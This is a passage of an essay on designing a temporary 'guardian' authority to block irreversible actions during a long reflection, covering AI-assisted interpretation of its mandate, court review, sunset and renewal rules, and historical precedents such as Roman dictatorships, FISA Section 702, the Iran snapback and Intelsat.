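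Storing an AI to interpret the mandate leaves open who writes the mandate and trains the AI on it. If the founders can retrain the AI whenever they dislike a ruling, they are the final interpreters. If nobody can retrain it, the guardian locks in the founders' understanding, including any mistakes, even though it was meant to prevent lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution worried enough about drift could stop investigating new philosophical ideas and, if it had the power, prevent everyone else from investigating them. A guardian that did this to protect its mandate would end the reflection.

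The AI should therefore serve as a witness, while human judges decide the disputes. The judges could ask it what the founders meant, publish its answer and explain any departure from it. This would make gradual reinterpretation much easier to notice, and the legislature or treaty parties that write the mandate could still change it deliberately.

### Dividing up the last word

An outside court should decide whether the mandate covers an action, because otherwise the guardian would be judging its own case. If the court can only lift blocks, not impose them, it has less power than the regress suggests, and neither body can widen the mandate alone. But the court could still let a dangerous action proceed without the guardian's agreement, so applicants would care a great deal about who the judges were. Kelsen's idea of openly political seats might suit rival powers, which could each name a few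 judges to a larger pool.

Drawing a new panel from that pool by lot for each case would make it harder to bribe the judges or pack the panel. It would also make rulings less consistent and reward repeated attempts. If 30% of the possible panels would release a probe, a company that could try three times would have a 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, chance of success. Each design should therefore get only one hearing unless its engineers change something relevant to the ruling.

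Another safeguard is a rule that the guardian cannot block an action when it is doubtful that the mandate covers it. American courts apply a similar rule in criminal law, the rule of lenity, under which they resolve serious ambiguity in the defendant's favor. On its own the rule is weak, because a judge who wants to uphold a block can say that the mandate is clear. Counting judges' votes is harder to evade. Suppose a panel has seven judges. Each has an independent 95% chance of saying that the mandate covers an action when it clearly does, and a 50% chance when the action is borderline.

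| Votes needed to uphold a block | Clear case upheld | Borderline case upheld |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.98% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 23% |
| 6 | 96% | 6% |
| 7 | 70% | 0.8% |

Requiring five votes seems best because it stops most doubtful blocks and very few clear ones. However, real judges would hear the same lawyers, so their votes wouldn't be independent.

The rule still gives companies a reason to design around the mandate. The probe that needs one chip from Earth might be one example, and if companies won every doubtful case, the guardian could permanently lose control of it. Contested rulings could therefore take effect temporarily. If only four judges think the mandate covers the probe, the block would last for one year while the mandate's writers decide whether to add such probes to the list. If they don't, the block would end, and no later panel could revive it. Even a five-vote ruling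 would apply only to the case before the panel, so a doubtful reading couldn't become the basis for a broader one.

The writers also need a political override for rulings they think are wrong. It should be able to narrow the court's reading of the mandate, but widening that reading should require a formal amendment. The ban on guardian members holding any other office would keep them from voting on an override or an amendment, unlike the Iranian clerics who serve on both councils. The override also shouldn't depend on one official's finding, as the 2026 exemption from the Endangered Species Act did.

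This arrangement is weakest when the writers are rival powers and one of them owns the probe. If an addition to the list needs everyone's consent, the owner can refuse and wait for the year to end. If the block continues until everyone agrees to lift it, any one power can keep a probe whose status is in doubt on the ground forever. The mandate could let a large majority make additions, so that the owner alone couldn't prevent one, but a power that expected to be outvoted might refuse to sign.

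## Making the authority expire when it could renew itself

A power that expected to be outvoted might still sign if it knew when the guardian would end. The usual way to promise this is a sunset clause, a rule that ends an authority on a set date unless somebody renews it. But if the guardian can influence who votes on renewal, what they know about the danger or what happens to them afterward, it can follow the clause and still keep its authority indefinitely.

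When Hanson warns of a reflection that never ends, he assumes an even worse rule, under which the regime continues by default and any small group that likes it can veto its end. Such groups would probably become more common as people got used to a static world.

### How short terms turn into long ones

In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill calls this kind of danger "lock-in escape velocity." He imagines the leaders of a new world government who can be fairly sure of staying in power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. Their control can also deepen. A group might at first only make sure that it stays in office, and start fixing particular laws or values later. So the point of no return could come well before anyone has the means to hold power forever. (MacAskill hopes that people could extend short pauses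 for reflection step by step in the same way.)

Whether such an authority ever ends depends mainly on whether renewal gets easier. If the chance of renewal is 90% at the end of every term, the authority will end eventually, after 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 terms on average. But if each renewal halves the remaining chance of ending, the chances of renewal are 90%, 95%, 97.5% and so on, and the chance that the authority never ends is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. After three renewals, the chance that it will ever end falls from about 19% to about 2.5%.

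Longer terms also help the authority survive. The table gives the chance that an authority with a first term of ten years still exists after 10,000 years.

| Length of terms | Renewal chance stays at 90% | Chance of ending halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| Always ten years | Almost zero | 81% |
| Each twice as long as the last | 39% | 81% |

To last 10,000 years, the authority needs 999 renewals if every term is ten years, but only nine if the terms double. A mandate can easily fix the length of a term, but this achieves very little unless the designer also stops the guardian from getting better at winning renewals, which is much harder.

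### Rome and Germany

For about three centuries, Rome's dictators stepped down on time. A consul appointed a dictator, usually at the senate's request, for a particular job such as fighting a war or holding an election. The dictator had to leave when the job was done, or after six months at the latest. He couldn't extend his own term, the consuls stayed in office alongside him, and his soldiers were mostly farmers who wanted to go home.

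The Romans appointed no dictators for over a century after 202 BC. In 82 BC, after Sulla won a civil war, a law made him dictator with no end date so that he could write new laws and settle the state. He resigned within about three years, but only because he chose to. Caesar's terms grew much as MacAskill describes. He was dictator for 11 days in 49 BC and later for about a year. He was then appointed for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC. A group of senators killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony passed a law abolishing the office.

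The power of a dictator survived the abolition of the title. Augustus turned down the dictatorship and instead took a ten-year command of the provinces where most of the army was. Cassius Dio writes that Augustus then received extensions of five, five, ten, ten and ten years, which lasted until his death. Each term had an expiry date, but nobody was in a position to enforce it. Later emperors took power for life but still held a celebration every ten years.

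Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the parliament (the Reichstag), including laws that departed from the constitution. The Act needed a two-thirds majority and passed 444 to 94, after the government had arrested or driven away all 81 Communist deputies. Nazi stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. The Act was due to expire on April 1, 1937, but by then the Nazi party was the only legal one, and a Reichstag filled with its deputies renewed the Act in 1937 and again in 1939. In May 1943 Hitler extended it by his own decree, without an end date.

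Expiry clauses had worked in Germany ten years earlier. In 1923, during the hyperinflation, parliament passed two enabling acts. The first was written to end if the governing coalition broke up, and it lapsed within weeks when that happened. The second ended on schedule in February 1924. The deputies who could have renewed them were still free to refuse. The later votes to renew Hitler's powers may have helped him, since they let judges and civil servants go on treating his decrees as lawful. A sunset clause could help a guardian that controlled its own renewal in the same way, because each renewal would make people seem to have consented again.

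### A surveillance law that ended while the surveillance continued

Even an independent legislature can find it hard to let a power end. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those exchanged with Americans, without a court order for each target. Congress gave the program an end date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

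In April 2026, members of Congress couldn't agree on privacy rules, so they extended the deadline for FISA Section 702 by ten days and then by another 45 (The Washington Times, 2026). They still hadn't agreed when the second extension ran out, and the law's automatic repeal took effect on June 12 (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had expected this to be the program's first meaningful lapse, since the Senate had missed the 2024 deadline only briefly.

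But the collection continued. A transition clause keeps existing orders in force until their own expiry dates, and the court that oversees the program had approved another year of it on March 17, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that has long pressed for reform. The program can therefore run for about nine months after the law behind it ended. In 2008, Yahoo tested an earlier version of the clause by refusing to cooperate during a gap between two surveillance laws, and the court ordered it to comply.

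Once members knew that collection would continue, they had less reason to hurry. A month after the repeal, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found them in no rush to act. Two Republican committee chairs had already asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap.

In November, voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress starting in January. The program's supporters then tried to renew it before the new members took office. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that these supporters included the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that there was a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill, which few members are willing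 to vote down.

The sunset clause still gave members who wanted a warrant requirement leverage they wouldn't have had over a permanent law. Renewal was also never assured, because Democratic support had collapsed in the spring after President Trump chose a loyalist to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. I would give a guardian the same clause and close the gaps around it.

A block that the guardian issues on its last day should expire within about a year. The renewal vote should be separate from any other bill and should not take place between an election and the day the new members take office.

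The voters also need the evidence before they vote. The court's March order was still secret in late June, although two senators had asked officials to publish it within 15 days. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* reports that Congress made 56 changes to the program in 2024, and that supporters and critics still couldn't agree on how to interpret even the public figures.

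### Reversing the default

The 2015 nuclear agreement gave Iran relief from UN sanctions in exchange for limits on its nuclear program. If Iran broke the limits, Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to bring the sanctions back. Security Council resolution 2231 avoided this by making the sanctions return by default, as Sievers and Daws (2015) explain in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*. Any party to the agreement could notify the Council of "significant non-performance." The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and if it didn't, they returned automatically.

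A permanent member could veto that resolution too, so any one of the five could bring the sanctions back. Some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto." All five had to accept the arrangement at the start, since any of them could have vetoed resolution 2231 itself.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on August 28, 2025. On September 19, the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes in favor and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favor, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the agreement for six months failed by the same count, as Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported. The sanctions returned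 when the 30 days ran out.

But the reversed default didn't cover the bodies that monitor the sanctions. A year later, the sanctions committee had no chair and was largely paralyzed, according to The National (2026). Russia and China, which deny that the sanctions legally returned, then vetoed an extension for the committee's panel of experts, although 11 members voted in favor (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

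The guardian's founding powers could use a similar rule to end its authority. Any of them could call a vote on whether the guardian should continue, and its authority would end unless enough of them voted yes. The rule would also have to cover the equipment, because a guardian that had lost its legal authority might still control the locks on every launch pad. The Iran sanctions had the opposite problem, since they had legal force but no working monitors.

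Some blockchain projects write software that makes a power expire. Lido, a service that pools deposits on Ethereum, gives a committee a button that pauses withdrawals for a limited time. The button works only once, and stops working on a set date even if nobody has pressed it. Lido's voters then have to approve a new one. The first ENS security council had the power to cancel proposals, but after two years anyone could trigger the removal of that power. The holders couldn't keep these powers by arguing about what the rules meant. But a veto that works only once would be a poor fit for a guardian, because someone planning a dangerous launch could first apply to launch a decoy and get the guardian to veto that instead.

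### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after about 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer "is an act of force and not of right." He reasoned that the earth belongs to the living, so one generation has no right to bind the next. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead within that time.

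Jefferson thought the power to repeal a law was no substitute for having it expire, because factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and a law can survive without majority support just because it is hard to remove. Madison answered that people would lose respect for a government they had to keep remaking, and that there might be gaps with no government. He also expected violent struggles over property as each expiry date approached.

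In Forethought's 2025 essay *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill revives Jefferson's idea by proposing that every major new law or institution include a reauthorization clause, because advanced AI may let people enforce a commitment indefinitely. He thinks this is especially compelling when nobody yet knows enough to make a good permanent decision, such as how to use resources in space. A temporary arrangement can also be easier to join, as it was with the satellite organization Intelsat.

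He suggests a period of 20 years, or one measured in "subjective" time, so that a law would end after a certain amount of computation. Subjective time would matter if AI greatly sped up events. For example, if computing doubled every year and the limit were 20 times the first year's amount, the total after four years would be 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 times that amount, and the law would end during the fifth year. But a guardian that could block new data centers could prolong its own term. Ending the term at the computing limit or after 20 years, whichever came first, would prevent it from extending its term beyond 20 years.

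Terms of 20 years are awkward for a very long reflection. To have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, a guardian would need a 99.86% chance of renewal each time. From the outside, a guardian that wins nearly every vote because people still need it would look much like one that has captured the voters. This is a good reason to prefer shorter reflections, or at least to expect several guardians in succession.

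### Who votes, and how many must agree

Only outsiders whom the guardian can't appoint, exclude or punish should vote on renewing its authority. The powers that signed the mandate are the obvious choice, although one of them might offer its vote in return for the release of a blocked project. To discourage this, the mandate could bar the guardian from lifting blocks in the months before a vote unless a court ordered it to. A separate auditor should report on whether the danger still exists, because the guardian knows the most about it and has the strongest reason to exaggerate it.

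The number of votes needed matters a great deal. Suppose there are five powers, each with an independent 10% chance of wanting the guardian to end when a term runs out.

| Votes needed to renew, out of five | Chance that the guardian ends | Average number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.86% | 117 |
| 4 | 8.1% | 12 |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 |

In the first row, a single supporter can keep the guardian going, which is the outcome Hanson fears. The last row follows the snapback rule and would let the power most eager to launch a probe get rid of the guardian on its own. Four votes out of five seems a reasonable compromise, at least to begin with.

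The number of votes needed for renewal could also rise each time to offset the guardian's growing influence. Suppose that influence cuts each power's chance of wanting the guardian to end from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. If the votes needed rise from three to four and then to five, the chance that the guardian ends still rises, from 0.86% to 2.3% and then to 12%. But with only five powers, the requirement can't rise further. If each power's chance of wanting the guardian to end keeps halving, the chance that it ends falls to about 6% at the next vote and 3% at the one after. The mandate therefore also needs a maximum number of terms, after which the powers would have to negotiate a new guardian from scratch.

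Votes achieve nothing if the guardian can keep blocking launches after losing one, so its keys should lose their power over time. The officers who hold the internet's root key normally produce three months of signatures at a time, which would run out if they stopped meeting. The guardian's keys could likewise stop working every few months unless outsiders renewed them. Its power could also fade gradually if the number of keys needed to block an action rose during its term. With seven holders who each have a 10% chance of being unavailable, raising the requirement from four keys to seven increases the chance that the guardian can't act from 0.27% to 52%.

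Keys that expire automatically will also expire during a war or an epidemic, when the outsiders may be unable to meet. When the keys expire, the signatory powers should jointly take control of the locks on launches that nobody could recall, rather than letting those locks open.

The ban on vetoing changes to the mandate should also cover the guardian's expiry, the renewal vote and the creation of any replacement, even if they would otherwise meet the test for irreversibility. Otherwise the guardian could plausibly argue that letting its authority lapse would close off options for good, because someone may launch a probe the next day.

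### Waiting for the guardian to end

A known end date gives applicants a reason to wait instead of making their projects safer. If a recall receiver would cost a company 10 and each year of delay costs it 3, it will install the receiver when the guardian has 20 years left. With two years left, waiting costs only 6, so it will wait. Other blocked applicants would make the same calculation, and many might launch in the same week.

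The Iran agreement had this problem. Resolution 2231 was due to expire in October 2025, and the power to bring back sanctions would have expired with it, which gave Iran a reason to stall. Britain says it offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors and negotiated seriously, but that Iran didn't. The three European governments gave notice about seven weeks before the deadline. They may have had good grounds, but they would also have lost the power if they had waited too long. A guardian in its last year might similarly block projects that it would otherwise have studied further and allowed.

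Making the date unpredictable would reduce both problems. For example, a public lottery each year could have a one in 20 chance of triggering a renewal vote, so that votes came every 20 years on average. But there would be an almost 8% chance of going 50 years without one, so the mandate would still need a latest date. A simpler option would be to stagger the dates, so that the guardian's authority over probes, claims to star systems and other classes of action expired in different years and they never all became legal on the same day.

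Holding the renewal vote two or three years before the end date would also help. If the guardian lost the vote, the powers would have time to agree on moratoria for the most dangerous actions. Both the applicants and everyone who wanted to stop them would know that the end was coming.

If a company waits 15 years for the guardian's authority to expire and then launches, the guardian has still achieved most of its purpose, because people have had 15 more years to think. The exception is an action that would be a terrible mistake at any time, which only a lasting prohibition can deal with.

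If a guardian ends too early, the powers can usually found another, but nobody may be able to correct one that never ends. That favors letting its authority over nearly everything lapse by default. The exception is probes that nobody can recall, because one launch during a week without a guardian could be as permanent as any regime. The joint locks on those probes should stay shut until the powers have voted on what replaces the guardian.

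## Founding the guardian when that step may be irreversible

When the guardian's authority expired, the powers that founded it would regain their legal rights, but the world might still differ from what it would have been without the guardian. The designers should therefore apply the same test to the founding that the guardian would apply to everyone else's actions.

By the point-of-commitment test from the oil-lease cases, a power doesn't necessarily commit itself by signing the mandate, because it can still refuse to obey while it controls its own launch sites. It loses that ability once the other powers could stop it from breaking the locks on its launch pads, which is also when the veto begins to bind it. A guardian strong enough to restrain its most powerful founder would therefore probably fail the test, and one that any founder could leave would pass but protect very little.

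### Stocker's objection

Ord's plan puts safety first and reflection second. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubted that the two could be separated. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he asks whether we can eliminate existential risks "without taking any momentous and irreversible decisions." He thought eliminating them might require a global government or a single dominant power, with authoritarian institutions that could stop people from acting in their own interest. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection adds that if reducing risk conflicts everywhere with keeping moral options open, it may make no sense to treat them as two stages with one taking precedence.

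The guardian is a good example of the problem because its founders would have to settle part of how to govern the world before the reflection began.

The best reply is that some early decisions settle much less than others. In another passage that Hanson quotes, Ord guesses that existential security needs only the "bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that would stop one or two countries from jeopardizing humanity's future. Launching self-replicating probes might settle how the galaxies are used, while a ban on launches would leave that open. So a small, deliberate restriction could prevent a much larger loss of options. This reply works for restrictions that people can lift later, but not if safety requires a dominant power or permanent changes to human minds.

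Another reply is that the stages can overlap. In *The Precipice*, Ord allows that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until humanity is safe, and thinks people should explore those while they work on safety. People could then reflect for a while, take the smallest protective step that seemed necessary, and reflect again. But this reply concedes Stocker's point about the order of the stages, and that point is a reason to found a guardian in small steps, if at all.

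### What dissolving the guardian would leave behind

The fair baseline is the world as it would have been if nobody had founded a guardian.

| Part of the guardian | Can the founders end it? | Could the world get back to where it would have been? |
|---|---|---|
| Office and legal powers | Yes, by a vote or by letting them expire | Mostly |
| Sensors and locks | Yes, if every power allows the removal | Partly, because people would still know how to build them |
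| Trained inspectors and enforcers | They can disband them | Partly, as people retire |
| Precedent | No | No |
| Habits of deference | Not by a decision | Perhaps, after a generation or more |
| Lost opportunities | No | Only where the opportunity is still there |

My main worry about the equipment is who will inherit it. A network that can find any hidden launch site would be extremely useful to the next government, which would have a reason to keep it running "for now" and might hire the people who know how to use it. The founders could reduce this risk by paying in advance to dismantle the network and by using sensors that detect launches and little else.

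The precedent a guardian sets is harder to remove. Once a guardian has existed, anyone proposing a stronger one can point out that the world has accepted this kind of authority before. If the guardian behaved badly, the precedent might instead discourage people from founding a better one.

A narrow guardian would change people's habits less than the static regime Hanson feared, since most of life would go on as usual. But people might still get used to leaving the largest decisions to it. Even after dissolving it, they might keep waiting for someone to give permission.

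Some opportunities that the guardian delays can be mostly recovered after it dissolves, but others are lost permanently. A company that has to wait 15 years to launch spacecraft to other galaxies can usually still do so afterward, and the expansion of the universe will have put only a very small share of the reachable galaxies out of range. But dissolving the guardian can't help someone who died waiting for a medicine it blocked.

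### Clauses meant to last forever

Constitution writers have sometimes tried to make decisions permanent. About four in five national constitutions in force at the end of 2015 had a clause that made certain amendments harder than ordinary ones or ruled them out entirely. A clause that rules them out is called an unamendable clause or an eternity clause.

Honduras's 1982 constitution barred anyone who had been president from serving again, and Article 374 forbade amending that ban. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a poll about calling an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents accused him of trying to escape the ban, and soldiers flew him out of the country. In 2012 Congress, headed by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. By 2015 Hernández was president, and the chamber ruled that the ban couldn't be applied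 because it conflicted with other rights. The chamber had the final say on what the constitution meant, so nobody had to amend the ban, and Hernández won a second term in 2017.

People can also get around an unamendable clause by replacing the whole constitution. Delaware's 1776 constitution made several things unamendable, including its two-chamber legislature and the state's name, "The Delaware State." In 1792 a convention wrote a new constitution that changed the name to the State of Delaware.

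*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) estimates that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years. It counts 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006, of which governments had replaced 518 and formally suspended another 82. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports a later count by two of the same researchers, in which only 14 of about 900 constitutions reached 100 years.

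These figures are weak evidence that foundings are usually reversible. About half of the replacements came into force within three years of a change of regime, and wars and other crises make a constitution more likely to end. If people could end a guardian only by a war or a coup, reversing its founding would exceed any sensible limit on the difficulty and harm of a reversal.

Replacing a constitution also doesn't erase it. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of constitutional texts and found a correlation of 0.53 between a new constitution and the one it replaced, where 1 would be a perfect match. After an amendment, the correlation was 0.98. Some of the similarity between a new constitution and its predecessor may exist only because constitutions tend to resemble one another.

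Chile's 1980 constitution is a clearer case of a founding that outlasted its founder. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship wrote it, and it stayed in force, with many amendments, after democracy returned. In 2020, 78% of voters chose to have a new constitution written, but voters rejected one draft in 2022 and another in 2023, so the old one remained. It didn't need an eternity clause, because it applies until people agree on a successor. A guardian whose authority continued until its founders agreed on a replacement could last in the same way.

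Flexible constitutions tend to last longer. Elkins and colleagues reason that a leader who finds the limits too tight can amend a flexible constitution but may have to overthrow a rigid one. The Local reports that the Norwegian constitution's great strength is how easy it is to change. This is a little awkward for a guardian's founders, since making the mandate easy to amend may also make it last longer. But a guardian that lasts because people keep fixing it is much less worrying than one they can't change. As with overrides of the court, only changes that narrow the mandate should be easy.

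### Intelsat's temporary terms

In the early 1960s, the United States wanted a single global network of communications satellites, and no other Western country could build one. The US created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the network with other countries. A US State Department *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) noted that American bargaining power might be at its peak in the first few years. The paper predicted that European governments would demand assurances about the final organization, perhaps as a condition for letting COMSAT run things in the meantime.

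In August 1964, 14 countries signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with about 60% of the votes and was certain to keep more than half. On 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans.

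The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the promise that made these terms acceptable. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Whatever the conference decided, the permanent arrangements had to protect members' investments and give everyone a chance to influence general policy.

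COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969) explains that the terms were temporary because no one could foresee everything that mattered in such a new field. They were also temporary so that the Europeans could accept a poor deal in 1964 and bargain from a stronger position later, when everyone expected the American technological lead to have shrunk. The permanent agreements did give the Europeans better terms. They capped the American vote at 40%, made separate regional systems easier to set up and took management away from COMSAT.

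But the new terms took effect only in February 1973, three years after the target date. The American negotiator recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the talks lasted 27 months, although President Nixon had expected them to finish within the first year. The interim agreements had no expiry date and stayed in force in the meantime, which suited the country with the most votes. A member's main protection was the right to leave on three months' notice.

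But a single holdout couldn't keep the old terms in force. English (1969), a COMSAT lawyer, argued in a memo in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II* that the permanent terms could take effect without every existing member, as long as those who stayed out received a fair financial settlement. In the end, signatures from two thirds of the members were enough.

Some of Intelsat's early choices outlasted the terms under which it made them. Forethought explains that the United States used its early influence to get satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because their simpler ground stations suited both poorer countries and the military. COMSAT also kept managing the system under contract for another six years. After that, according to the Washburn interview, the new organization had to contract as much of the work to COMSAT as was practicable.

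A guardian's founders could borrow the temporary terms, the promised conference and the two-thirds rule. They should put off lasting technical choices. For example, they could use existing launch-licensing offices and inspectors on loan from national agencies before building any locks of their own. They can't safely copy the three months' notice, because a power that wants to launch a probe would use it.

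Other countries will also accept temporary terms only if they expect to bargain at least as well later. If the leading power's advantage is growing, the next negotiation will go worse for everyone else, so they have good reason to insist on permanent protections now. This could easily happen in space, where the first country to use other planets' resources could pull further ahead every year.

An institution can be founded in stages with its final form already decided. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the text of a final treaty and a series of steps leading up to it. Governments can more easily see what they are joining, but they have less room to learn along the way than Intelsat's members had.

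### Extending a short pause

MacAskill's "bootstrapping" proposal, in his post for Forethought, starts with an even smaller step. The country leading in AI would pause its most advanced development for one month. If its decision-makers then thought they needed more time, they would extend the pause by another month, and later perhaps by several. He thinks a leading country could do this alone without losing its lead. Each decision would draw on what people had learned by then, including from better AI advisers.

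In another version, the leading country invites representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with advanced AI. They could adopt one that lasts a year, then renegotiate it. The process might end within months or continue for thousands of years.

If each extension were twice as long as the period before it, ten extensions would turn a one-month pause into one of 2,047 months, or about 170 years. This looks a lot like lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each term to secure a longer one. A commenter on the EA Forum version of Forethought's post made this point, observing that with ever longer conventions, the world is gradually locked in for longer and longer stretches.

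The same commenter pointed out that rulers who entrench themselves want the same thing throughout and just get better at securing it, whereas people who reflect may change their minds about whether to continue. That is true, but they could come to want either more reflection or less. MacAskill hopes that a little reflection will convince important decision-makers that they need much more. Hanson fears that people will come to see endless reflection as ideal, and Stocker asks why, after 10,000 years of shared philosophy, we would "ever want to stop." All three describe people who come to want more reflection after they start. Someone who was reflecting would find it hard to tell whether they had become wiser or had just got used to it.

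So bootstrapping seems to differ from step-by-step entrenchment only in who decides on each extension and whether they can still refuse. A pause stays reversible if the people who want to end it can do so as easily at the tenth extension as at the first. That could be true if laboratories stop work but keep their staff and machines. It stops being true if someone spends the pause building the equipment to enforce the next one, which is what founding a guardian in stages would involve.

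Even a one-month pause gives a lot of power to whoever calls it. In MacAskill's first example, the leading country alone decides whether to stop or resume. Extending a guardian's term should require the consent of several powers, including some that expect to gain from ending it.

Another commenter on Forethought's post worried that people who favor fast progress will oppose a short pause because they will see it as the start of a very long one. Hiding the plan would be dishonest. The founders could instead promise a maximum total length at the start, but they would lose some of the flexibility that makes bootstrapping attractive.

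### When founding a guardian keeps more options open

Deciding not to found a guardian can also be irreversible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into a permanent one by taking unclaimed resources within the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so whoever captured a large share of it could outgrow every rival without fighting a war. The rivals might then be unable to found anything the winner opposed, including a guardian.

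Suppose that without a guardian there is a 20% chance that someone will close off most of humanity's options for good, and that a guardian would halve this to 10%. But the guardian might itself become permanent. If the chance of that is *r*, options stay open with probability 0.9 × (1 − *r*), compared with 0.8 without a guardian. Founding one is better only if *r* is below 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%.

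| Chance of losing most options without a guardian | Chance with a guardian, apart from the guardian's own permanence | Highest acceptable chance that the guardian becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% |

A guardian whose renewal became easier each time, like the authority with an 81% chance of lasting forever, would be worth founding only if disaster were almost certain without it.

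In the table, a permanent guardian counts as just as bad as the losses it prevents. If it were only half as bad, the founders in the second row could accept a 22% chance of permanence. However, the founders would estimate both the danger and their own guardian's safety, and they would probably be too optimistic about the guardian.

Founding the guardian would be the more reversible choice only if the danger without it were large and likely to arrive before the powers could agree on moratoria that achieved most of what the guardian would. The guardian would have to reduce that danger substantially. Outsiders would have to control its renewal and be physically able to shut it down, even if its staff refused to leave. People would also have to be able to get rid of the equipment and habits it left behind without too much hardship.

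The founders could test some of this before committing themselves. For two years, they could give a small guardian authority over one kind of action where a gap would do little harm, such as registering claims to other star systems. They would then dissolve it, remove its equipment, send its staff home and check a year later whether each power could act as freely as before. A small guardian would be easier to dissolve than a full one, so success wouldn't prove much. But if the powers found reasons to keep even this one going, they shouldn't found the larger one.
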